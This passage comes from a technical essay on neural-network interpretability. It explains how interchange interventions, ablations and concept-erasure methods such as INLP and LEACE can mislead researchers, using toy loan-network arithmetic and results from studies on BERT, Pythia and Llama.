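- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the program's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

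They consider these reasonable in practice, and they proved that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

The "and" network is small enough to show how the proof works. A contrived program for the same task first checks whether *p* and *q* are equal, stores the result as *E*, and then answers "*E* and *p*". The program is right for all four inputs, but the network itself never compares *p* with *q*. If we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, the map can turn the activation for input 1 into (1, 1), that for input 2 into (2, 2), and so on. Either number alone then identifies the whole input, and we assign the first number to *E*.

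If we next swap *E* from (0, 0), where *p* and *q* are equal, into (1, 0), where they are not, the program predicts true. The mapped activation becomes (1, 3), which no input produces, so the map can turn it back into any unused activation. We can choose one for which the network answers true, such as 2 for both neurons. We can do the same for the other new combinations, giving each its own activation, because infinitely many are available. Accuracy is then 100%.

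The map in this proof is a lookup table. It reads off the inputs, works out the program's answer, and picks an activation that produces it. The network only has to keep a record of the input and be able to give every answer. The general proof does the same one layer at a time, and it needs a countable set of inputs so that there are always unused real numbers for more entries.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that it can be learned from a limited number of examples, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained small reversible neural networks to serve as maps. On the pair-matching task, rotations could no longer find the two equality variables in the third layer, but these more flexible maps found them in every layer. These maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights that had never learned the task.

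In the language-model experiment, the task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The program has one variable, for the order in which the names appear. The models came from Pythia, a family of small open models, and ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learned the task, yet the flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The maps must therefore have learned the task themselves. The untrained models do not satisfy the fifth assumption, so the experiments show the result in cases the theorem does not cover.

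On the pair-matching task, however, no map could make the network behave as if it stored the first object, which the researchers attributed to the limited size of their maps. The language-model maps also had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training.

### Why only linear maps?

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this part of their definition, so that a network implements a program only relative to a chosen class of maps. They connect the problem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who said that if any mapping between physical and computational states will do, claims about what a system computes become trivial. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations among the system's parts. That requirement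 isn't enough to rule out the lookup table, which gets every swap right.

One reason to use linear maps in particular is that if a linear function can read a variable from an activation, later parts of the network probably can too. Another is that researchers have already used them to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But if most people search with linear tools, they will mostly find linear variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store some variables non-linearly, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position.

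The Pythia experiments also offer some support for linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the linear maps became more accurate, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of it. Geiger and colleagues choose not to build linearity into their theory in *Causal Abstraction*, preferring to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test.

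That seems the better approach, and the failure on new names suggests how to do it. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. A map that acts as a lookup table meets the first condition but only appears to meet the second, because the map uses the information and the network doesn't. There is little reason to expect such a map to work on inputs outside its table. How different the new inputs should be is still a matter of judgement, since the same flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names.

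### A linear map that joins two unrelated directions

Spurious matches are still possible when the maps are restricted to linear ones. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are"). They add one neuron that records the subject's gender but doesn't connect to anything later in the network.

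As an invented example, suppose *g* is that neuron, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Suppose also that *n* controls the verb, which is singular if *n* is below zero and plural if it is above. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so *n* is −1 for each. A linear map that turns (*g*, *n*) into (*g*, *n* − *g*) takes "the man" to (−1, 0). Replacing the first number with the 1 from "the woman" gives (1, 0). Mapping back gives *n* = 0 + 1 = 1, and the model writes "the man are". The swap makes the verb seem to depend on gender, although only *n* controls it.

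Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. One direction tells the inputs apart, another changes the output, and the map joins them although the model does not. They proved that an invertible linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the two classes of input are far enough apart relative to the spread within each class. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. (Other swaps succeed through pathways that the network normally leaves unused.)

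They then found such features in real models. In Pythia 1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation let the subject's gender control the verb. Nobody would propose that the model runs such a program, so the result is harmless in itself. Their other case is more worrying because it involves a program that researchers had seriously proposed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and one would expect it to have a variable for carrying the one. Swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a two-dimensional subspace in which such swaps worked well, but removing it lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten. The removal is not conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated, but the small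 drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model uses this subspace to carry.

They also found a way to tell genuine variables from parasitic cases. With a genuine variable, such as whether the subject is plural, the unaltered sentences already lie in the part of the subspace that produces their own verb form. In the two parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

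### Deciding what the variable is

Calling the gender swap spurious depends on knowing that a subject's gender has nothing to do with whether an English verb is plural, which people know from speaking English and which isn't part of the theory of causal abstraction. According to a 2026 argument addressed to interpretability researchers, all causal claims about networks depend on human knowledge in this way, because people have to define the variables before they can use causal graphs, interventions or effects. Someone who concludes that a component makes a model truthful has already decided what counts as truthful. "Helpful" and "helpful without creating legal risk for the company" are different variables and lead to different hypotheses. On this view, restricting the maps to linear ones is also a human choice, and people can check it only by looking at examples and judging whether the results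 make sense.

The argument comes with a proposal that researchers describe each variable in ordinary language, have a language model judge which texts fit the description, and have people check samples of the labels and interventions. Researchers would also publish their code, the labelling procedure and the results of the human checks, so that a critic could go through a hundred examples and suggest a better definition. The precedent is John Snow, who investigated cholera in London in 1854 by going door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water.

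Such an audit would catch some of the mistakes described here. For example, anyone who read the remaining loan files would notice that group and neighbourhood always vary together. The audit would miss other mistakes, because people can read a text but not an activation, and because they can agree completely about which texts are formal without knowing whether the contractions or the slang should change with the formality. Once people have fixed a definition and a map, it is a matter of fact, not judgement, whether the swaps still give the predicted answers for names that weren't used to build the map.

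## Removing a concept and reading the result

An interchange intervention gives the network a different value of a concept. Researchers can also try to remove the concept and see how well the network does without it. This method is appealing largely because it requires no second input and no program to predict the answers. But it raises the question of what the input would have been like without the concept, which interchange interventions avoid.

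### What an activation without the concept stands for

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, consider the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock" because the subject is singular. Changing the subject's number to plural inside the network clearly corresponds to editing the text to "The boys with the keys". Removing the number has no equivalent edit, because every English noun has grammatical number.

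Canby and colleagues compared removing a concept with swapping it, using the same trained classifiers for both. When they tested the results with separate probes, the swap scored as complete and the removal as far from complete. They attribute the removal's low score to the idea of removal rather than the particular method. But they had trained the probes only on ordinary activations, so the low score may partly reflect how probes behave on activations unlike any in their training data.

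"Without number" could also mean that the text doesn't reveal the number, as in "the sheep by the gate", which could be one animal or twenty. Similarly, if race is a position in a social system, there may be nobody in the United States without a race, but a résumé signed "J. Jones" can give no hint of race. Removing a concept makes more sense as an attempt to conceal it than to abolish it. However, readers tend to guess what they can't see from the rest of the text, as Dafoe and colleagues' readers did when they guessed a country's region from its politics. Whoever removes a concept has to decide whether to block those guesses too.

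### Four ways to ablate a component

Researchers who ablate a component can choose among several replacement values, and the choice determines what the result shows. The last column below gives the average squared change in the score when each replacement is applied to the second number of the loan network's activation, which carries the neighbourhood. It assumes that the two groups are the same size.

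| Ablation | Replacement | Question | Change in loan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component added nothing? | 0.5 |
| Mean | Its average over many inputs | What if it always added its usual amount? | 0.25 |
| Resample | Its value on a random input | What if it described some other input? | 0.5 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the network do without this information? | 0.25 |

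Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and explained why the results differ. Replacing a value deletes information the network was using. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. In the loan network, a zero makes every applicant look like a resident of neighbourhood 0, and a random value makes some look like residents of the wrong neighbourhood. Deletion accounts for 0.25 of the change, and spoofing for the rest.

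By definition, the optimal constant does no more damage than any other replacement that ignores the input. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. On this task, then, most of the damage from the older methods came from the replacements disrupting the later layers.

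Zero ablation is the harshest form of ablation because later layers may rely on a component's usual value as a constant, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tries to cut a model down to the parts that one task needs, and has to keep more components when it sets the others to zero than when it sets them to their averages.

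An average can also be an unusual value. If two neurons' values always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which they never reach. Mueller (2024) repeats this example from the researcher Neel Nanda in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Mueller considers zero a principled choice only for units that are normally zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Zero may also be one of the concept's ordinary values. In the loan network, setting *A* to 0 puts every applicant in group 0 instead of making their group unknown. This changes the group of half the applicants and has no effect on the rest.

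### Removing every direction that a probe can find

Ablation suits a component that researchers have already located. To remove a concept that may be spread across an activation, they usually look for the directions from which a linear probe can read it. If a probe's weights point along *v*, the following projection removes whatever lies in that direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

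After one direction is removed, a new probe can often still detect the concept from the remaining directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a concept by removing it. They hid a word from BERT, removed the directions that encoded a grammatical property from the last-layer activation at that word's position, and checked whether BERT could still guess the word. Almost any damage to an activation makes a model worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT guessed about 57% of the words correctly before any removal.

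| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 820 | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 240 | 84% | 55% | 33% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 95 | 91% | 57% | 48% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 86% | 57% | 57% |

Probes could read the start of a phrase about as well as the part of speech, but removing the phrase-start information made almost no difference. The main result was that a model may not use information that probes can read from it. Without the random control, grammatical role would look like the most important property in the table, when in fact INLP had removed so many directions that hardly any of the activation remained.

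Removing part-of-speech information from BERT mostly hurt its predictions of small grammatical words. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say", as one would expect if it had lost information about what kind of word belongs in the gap.

Still, beating the random control shows only that the removed directions matter more than random ones, and they could matter because they carry information other than part of speech. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they gave BERT the correct part of speech back as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy rose to 66%, so the loss of part-of-speech information could account for the damage. Accuracy exceeded the original 57% because the label is also a clue to the hidden word. The researchers nevertheless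 urged caution about causal interpretations.

### LEACE and the condition it guarantees

INLP removes far more than it has to. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what is necessary. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, if and only if every group has the same average activation:

$$E[h' \mid Z = 1] = E[h' \mid Z = 0]$$

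Here *Z* is the concept and *h′* is the edited activation. The proof in one direction is short. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation. If both groups have the same average activation, the probe's average output is the same for both. With a convex measure of error, variation around that output cannot reduce the error. Researchers call this condition linear guardedness.

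Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions (whitening). It then projects out the directions in which the group averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, there is only one such direction.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, one layer at a time, with 18 classes. INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the earlier finding about where BERT uses parts of speech was partly a result of the method.

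They also used LEACE to erase parts of speech from every layer of larger models, so that later layers could not recover them. This raised the error of LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69, and an older erasure method raised it to 3.24. The researchers concluded that the older method would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech. LEACE may exaggerate it too. It raised the error of Pythia 6.9B from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 that guessing from word frequencies alone would have given. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should not do worse than that.

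### A classifier that never used the concept

The strongest evidence against amnesic probing came from models in which the right answer was already known. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so the concept was no help in predicting the label. They then removed the concept with INLP. An accurate test would show no effect.

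In one experiment, the classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "no" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. Whenever the researchers fitted INLP on data in which the concept and the correct answer were correlated, the classifier then guessed at random. The accuracy of classifiers for tweets fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all of these classifiers relied on a concept they had never used.

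The probe causes this problem. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe trained to separate the classes by the widest margin will also use a correlated feature if that feature helps with the examples nearest the boundary, even when the network stores the concept separately and perfectly. Projecting out such a probe's direction removes some of the correlated feature and mixes the two. Stopping the removal early does not solve this, because on an artificial task where the concept and the answer agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier had become more sensitive to the concept by the time its accuracy began to drop. At that point, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points.

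Overlapping directions can do the same damage even if the probe is perfect. In the loan network, the widest-margin probe for the group has the weights (0.8, −0.6). It reads *A* without error and ignores *B* completely. But projecting out its direction leaves only what lies along *b*, and because *a* leans towards *b*, that includes some of the group:

$$h' = (0.6A + B)\, b$$

The score is now 0.6*A* + *B*. The network has started to use the group, and the gap between the groups' average scores has doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. If the groups are the same size, a probe can still identify the group for 90% of applicants, so INLP runs a second round, which removes the only remaining direction and gives everybody a score of 0.

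### Erasing the group from the loan files

It seems more sensible to project out the difference between the group averages, since that difference is what linear guardedness forbids. In the loan network it is the steering vector from before, $d = a + 0.6b = (1.36,\ 0.48)$. After the projection, a unit of any direction *x* changes the score by

$$w \cdot x - \frac{(x \cdot d)(w \cdot d)}{d \cdot d}$$

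With $w \cdot d = 0.6$ and $d \cdot d = 2.08$, the neighbourhood's effect falls from 1 to 1 − (1.2 × 0.6)/2.08, or 0.654. The group's effect changes from 0 to −(1.36 × 0.6)/2.08, or −0.392. The gap between the average scores is −0.392 + 0.6 × 0.654, which is 0.

The erasure worked in that no linear probe can recover the group and the groups have equal average scores. The scores also changed, which under amnesic probing would count as evidence that the original network used the group. But the network began using the group by itself only after the erasure. Of two applicants from the same neighbourhood, the one in group 1 now gets the lower score.

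LEACE does not prevent this. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a concept by steering is the same as LEACE when the activations average zero and are already whitened. The loan activations aren't, so LEACE gives a different result from the plain projection. It turns the score into

$$B - 0.6A + 0.3$$

This assumes groups of equal size, but unequal sizes would change only the constant. The neighbourhood keeps its full effect of 1, but the group gets an effect of −0.6. In the formula, each applicant's neighbourhood now counts relative to what is typical of their group, so living in neighbourhood 1 earns less credit for a member of group 1, because most of that group lives there. A lender would need to know the applicant's group to calculate this.

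A better linear eraser would not avoid the problem. If the neighbourhood's effect is β and the group's effect is α, the gap in average scores is α + 0.6β. Closing the gap while the neighbourhood still affects the score requires α = −0.6β, whichever eraser one uses. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When a concept and a task are correlated, an edit can hide the concept from linear probes both in the whole population and among examples with the same task label only if it also destroys the linear signal for the task.

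They propose erasing the concept only within each task label. Applied within each neighbourhood, their method replaces an applicant's group with the share of that neighbourhood's residents who belong to group 1, and the score doesn't change. The replacement corresponds to a possible file that leaves out the group and lets the reader guess it from the address.

| Removal | Effect of neighbourhood | Effect of group | Gap in average scores |
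|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| One round of INLP | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Projecting out the difference in averages | 0.654 | −0.392 | 0 |
| LEACE | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Erasure within neighbourhoods | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

SPLINCE adds to LEACE the requirement that the activations keep their covariance with the task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both methods from one framework, in which both require the edited activation to have no covariance with the concept. SPLINCE's additional requirement makes the result worse here. If the task is the neighbourhood and the groups are the same size, SPLINCE raises the neighbourhood's effect to 1.56 and changes the group's to −0.94.

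He and colleagues found the same pattern in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. They were studying privacy, not whether a network uses a concept, so they trained new classifiers on the activations after erasing the concept. The classifiers had to detect a collapsed lung, and the erased concept was a chest tube, which is used to treat one. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

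They measured how often a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. LEACE lowered this score for a linear lung classifier from 0.907 to 0.731, while erasure within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865. Collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to detect than those without one before erasure, but harder after LEACE, the same reversal that gives the group its −0.6 in the loan network. LEACE also hid the tube no better among patients with the same diagnosis, where the best attack detected it with a score of 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after erasure within each diagnosis.

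Erasure within neighbourhoods gives the right answer for the loan network if the question is whether the group matters with the neighbourhood held fixed. But a researcher must first choose to hold the neighbourhood fixed, which is the decision Leavitt asks researchers to make about *v*. For a concept like formality, whose constituents are many and disputed, it is much less clear what the strata should be.

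A changed output after an erasure is evidence that the network was using something in the removed directions, provided that removing random directions does less damage and that the edit has not simply disrupted the later layers. It doesn't show that the network was using the concept itself. Elazar and colleagues' second control would not help in the loan network, because restoring the group and retraining the final step lets the network reconstruct the neighbourhood exactly, so its scores recover in full.

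### When removal changes nothing

If erasing a concept doesn't change a network's behavior, the concept may have survived the erasure. Linear guardedness requires only that the groups have equal averages. Suppose a number is always 0 for one group and is −1 or 1, equally often, for the other. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe is useless, but a neural network can identify the group every time by taking the absolute value.

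He et al. measured how much of a concept survives LEACE in photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser and 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. So even if the output doesn't change after LEACE, later layers may still use the concept in a non-linear way.

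Later layers can also recover a concept from the rest of the text. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on subsequent layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The removal may also come too late, after the network has used the concept. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer had no effect, and they suggest that BERT uses these boundaries in earlier layers and no longer uses them by the last. Erasing a concept from every layer addresses both possibilities but does more damage to everything else.

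Even completely removing a concept can fail to reveal a real cause if the network has a second one. Mueller illustrates this situation, known in philosophy as overdetermination, with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if you take away either rock, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

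In a network, suppose that one component responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, each with a value of 0 or 1, and that a later component promotes the names of countries by

$$\min(1,\ \text{geography} + \text{politics})$$

Suppose two components both have a value of 1 on a text about a border dispute. Ablating either one alone leaves the result at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. A researcher who ablates components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the result.

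Backups cause a slightly different problem. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks it and his does nothing, but his would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller interprets two findings from 2023 this way. One is that a language model had backup attention heads, which take over when someone ablates the heads that normally do a job. Attention heads are components that move information between word positions. The other finding is the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. Such self-repair makes the original component look less important than it is. The backup is also easy to miss, because it has an effect only once the original is gone.

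It is uncertain how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also acknowledged that the effects of similar components usually add together, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. He was unsure how far the problem extends to erasing a concept rather than ablating single components. If an erasure covers an entire layer through which all the information must pass, the information has no second route at that depth, but later layers could still recompute the concept and provide a backup.

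He recommends switching components on as well as removing them. In a text with neither geographical nor political terms, switching on either component raises the result from 0 to 1, which reveals the cause that ablation missed. Like steering, this shows only what a component *can* do. Researchers can also remove components in combination. They cannot try every combination in a large network, so he suggests a greedy search, which keeps the most effective removal found so far and looks for the next one to add.

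An unchanged output is informative when the removal had a fair chance of changing it. If non-linear probes also fail to find the concept, later layers don't recover it, and adding it back in other texts has no effect either, the network probably doesn't need the concept for that behaviour on similar inputs. If the only evidence is that a linear probe's accuracy fell to chance and the output stayed the same, we can safely conclude only that the network can produce this output without the linearly readable form of the concept at that layer.

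## Measuring how much else an intervention changes

An intervention can leave traces of the old value or disturb concepts it was supposed to preserve. Canby and colleagues therefore measure both completeness, which is how fully an intervention changes its target, and selectivity, which is how little it changes anything else. They estimate the two with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that the interventions use.

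Suppose an intervention should make the subject of a sentence plural and leave the number of a second noun alone. If the validation probe for the subject then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Say the probe for the second noun gave "plural" 0.95 before the intervention and 0.57 after it. The reading moved by 0.38, and the most it could have moved is 0.95, so selectivity is 1 − 0.38/0.95, or 0.6. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with the harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

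$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 + 0.6} = 0.72$$

An intervention that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0. The harmonic mean of the two scores is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. For removals, completeness is 1 when the probe gives every value of the concept the same probability and 0 when the probe is still certain of the value.

Selectivity counts every change in another concept as damage, although a researcher who wants a within-group effect needs the associated traits to change too.

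### Swaps and removals in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six intervention methods on BERT with sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the only other property they tracked was the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). In their test sentences, that noun was singular after about 86% of the singular subjects and 71% of the plural ones, so the two properties were mildly correlated. They removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data. They left it in the data for the interventions because researchers often cannot remove it in practice.

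The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method set to the strength that gave its best harmonic mean. FGSM nudges an activation until a non-linear probe predicts the new value. Two similar methods scored slightly lower. AlterRep pushes the activation across the boundaries of the linear probes that INLP trains. INLP and RLACE both project directions out of the activation.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Harmonic mean |
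|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both completeness and selectivity. Stronger interventions were generally more complete but less selective. FGSM and its relatives did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three.

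The oddity of a noun without grammatical number may not explain the whole gap between AlterRep and INLP. AlterRep swaps one value for another, so it only has to push hard enough to outweigh what remains of the old value, whereas INLP has to remove everything a probe can detect. INLP's score of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average.

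### When the judge is another probe

Those validation probes were non-linear, while INLP and RLACE remove only information that linear probes can detect. When Canby and colleagues used linear validation probes instead, both methods scored as more complete and less selective. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, but the scores clearly depend on the validation probes as well as the intervention.

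The probes used to score the intervention have other limits besides being trained only on ordinary activations. A linear probe becomes more confident the further an activation lies from its boundary, so an extreme intervention can get a perfect completeness score even if no sentence would produce the resulting activation. The probe for the second noun was also right only 88.4% of the time before any intervention.

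A more basic problem is that the network may not use the information the probe reads. Suppose a network stores the subject's number twice, and the probe reads one copy while the later layers use the other. Judged by the probe, changing the first copy would count as complete even though it had no effect on the verb, and changing the second would count as a failure even though it switched the verb between singular and plural.

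Canby and colleagues therefore also looked at the verbs. BERT chose the right form 98.6% of the time before the interventions and almost never after AlterRep, which is good evidence that AlterRep changed something BERT uses. But the verb's form doesn't depend on "keys", so it can't be used to check whether "keys" stayed plural, and selectivity is still measured only by the probe.

### Asking about Paris after swapping in Tokyo

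*RAVEL*, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), uses the model's answers to questions, instead of a probe, to judge an intervention's effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each has several attributes; a city's are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a researcher thinks that part of the activation encodes a city's continent. They copy that part from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now output "Asia". If they make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", the model should still output "French". The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the *Iso* score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The final score is the average of the two.

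| Method, on Llama 2 7B | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same search, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would average about 50%, which is higher than the sparse autoencoder's average. Huang and colleagues generally test only facts that the model already gets right, so doing nothing would score close to 100% on *Iso* and close to 0% on *Cause*. The harmonic mean avoids this problem because it would be close to 0% for such an intervention.

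Swapping more dimensions again raised *Cause* and lowered *Iso*. With ordinary distributed alignment search, a swap meant to change the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Adding the second training goal mostly fixed this, but the method still could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had difficulty with these same pairs. Huang and colleagues think this reflects how the model organises its knowledge, which seems reasonable because methods with different training goals had the same difficulty.

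Some of these attributes depend on others, so it isn't clear that an intervention should change only one. A city's country determines its continent, but if a swap moves Paris to Japan, a perfect *Iso* score requires the model to keep placing Paris in Europe. The improved search largely managed to separate such attributes, which suggests that Llama 2 represents country and continent in a way that lets a researcher set them separately. Even so, a city in Japan can't be in Europe, and a model that moved Paris to Asia would lose points for a correct inference.

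### Four concepts in artificial sentences

Geography questions come with whatever correlations the world happens to have. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, set the correlations themselves. They wrote a grammar that generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labels:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
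- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

For example, the sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. Repeating some sentences more often can set the correlation between positive sentiment and science anywhere from 0 to 1.

They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, without changing the models' weights. They used the correlated data to train only the tools for finding features, which were linear probes and four kinds of sparse autoencoder. Three of the autoencoders (ReLU, Top-K and SpADE) work on single activations and differ in how they determine which features are active. The fourth, which they call a sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the differences between pairs of activations.

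Without any intervention, the features looked well separated. Probes matched the labels best until the correlation reached 0.9, and the shift autoencoder did equally well at every correlation. Most autoencoder features helped predict only one concept, although a probe typically needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one of these features would change only one concept.

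To test this, they took the autoencoder feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "science", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Linear probes on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. They define selectivity differently from Canby and colleagues:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

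Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in value *j* when they steer the feature for value *i*. The sum covers only the values of the other three concepts, so making news less likely when steering towards science doesn't lower the score. A perfectly selective feature would have an infinite score. The table shows the average score over features, with the best feature's score in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
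|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

At a score of 0.29, the other concepts together moved about 3.4 times as far as the target. That total is a sum over seven to nine values, so each moved, on average, between 0.4 and 0.5 times as far as the target. Steering pushed its target in the right direction, and a few features were fairly selective. Mueller and colleagues also calculated the reverse score, which compares a concept's response to its own feature with its response to the features for other concepts. It averaged between 0.23 and 0.76.

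Correlation in the training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. In four of the six comparisons, selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest another cause, citing earlier work that found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from the ones that control it in the output. A feature that detects science very well can therefore be a poor way to make the model produce it. The experiment used simple sentences and only four concepts, and it again measured effects with a probe, which here read activations after an unusually strong intervention.

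### Effects that add up and still spill over

One might guess that the spillover comes from features interfering with each other. Mueller and colleagues checked by steering two features in the same run and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta(i \text{ and } j \text{ together}) = \Delta(i \text{ alone}) + \Delta(j \text{ alone})$$

The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an *R*² between 0.98 and 1.00. Features whose effects add up in this way are called disjoint. The shift autoencoder's result follows from arithmetic, because this autoencoder steers the last layer and a linear probe reads that same layer. The result is a real finding for the ReLU and Top-K autoencoders, because they steer a middle layer that is followed by several non-linear layers.

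Disjoint features can be unselective because the effects of two pushes can add up even when each push changes both features. In the loan network, where *a* and *b* have a dot product of 0.6, a push of 1 along *a* raises the first feature's reading by 1 and the second's by 0.6. A push of 1 along *b* raises the second by 1 and the first by 0.6. Both pushes together raise each reading by 1.6, exactly the sum of their separate effects. Effects add up this way in any linear system, however much its directions overlap.

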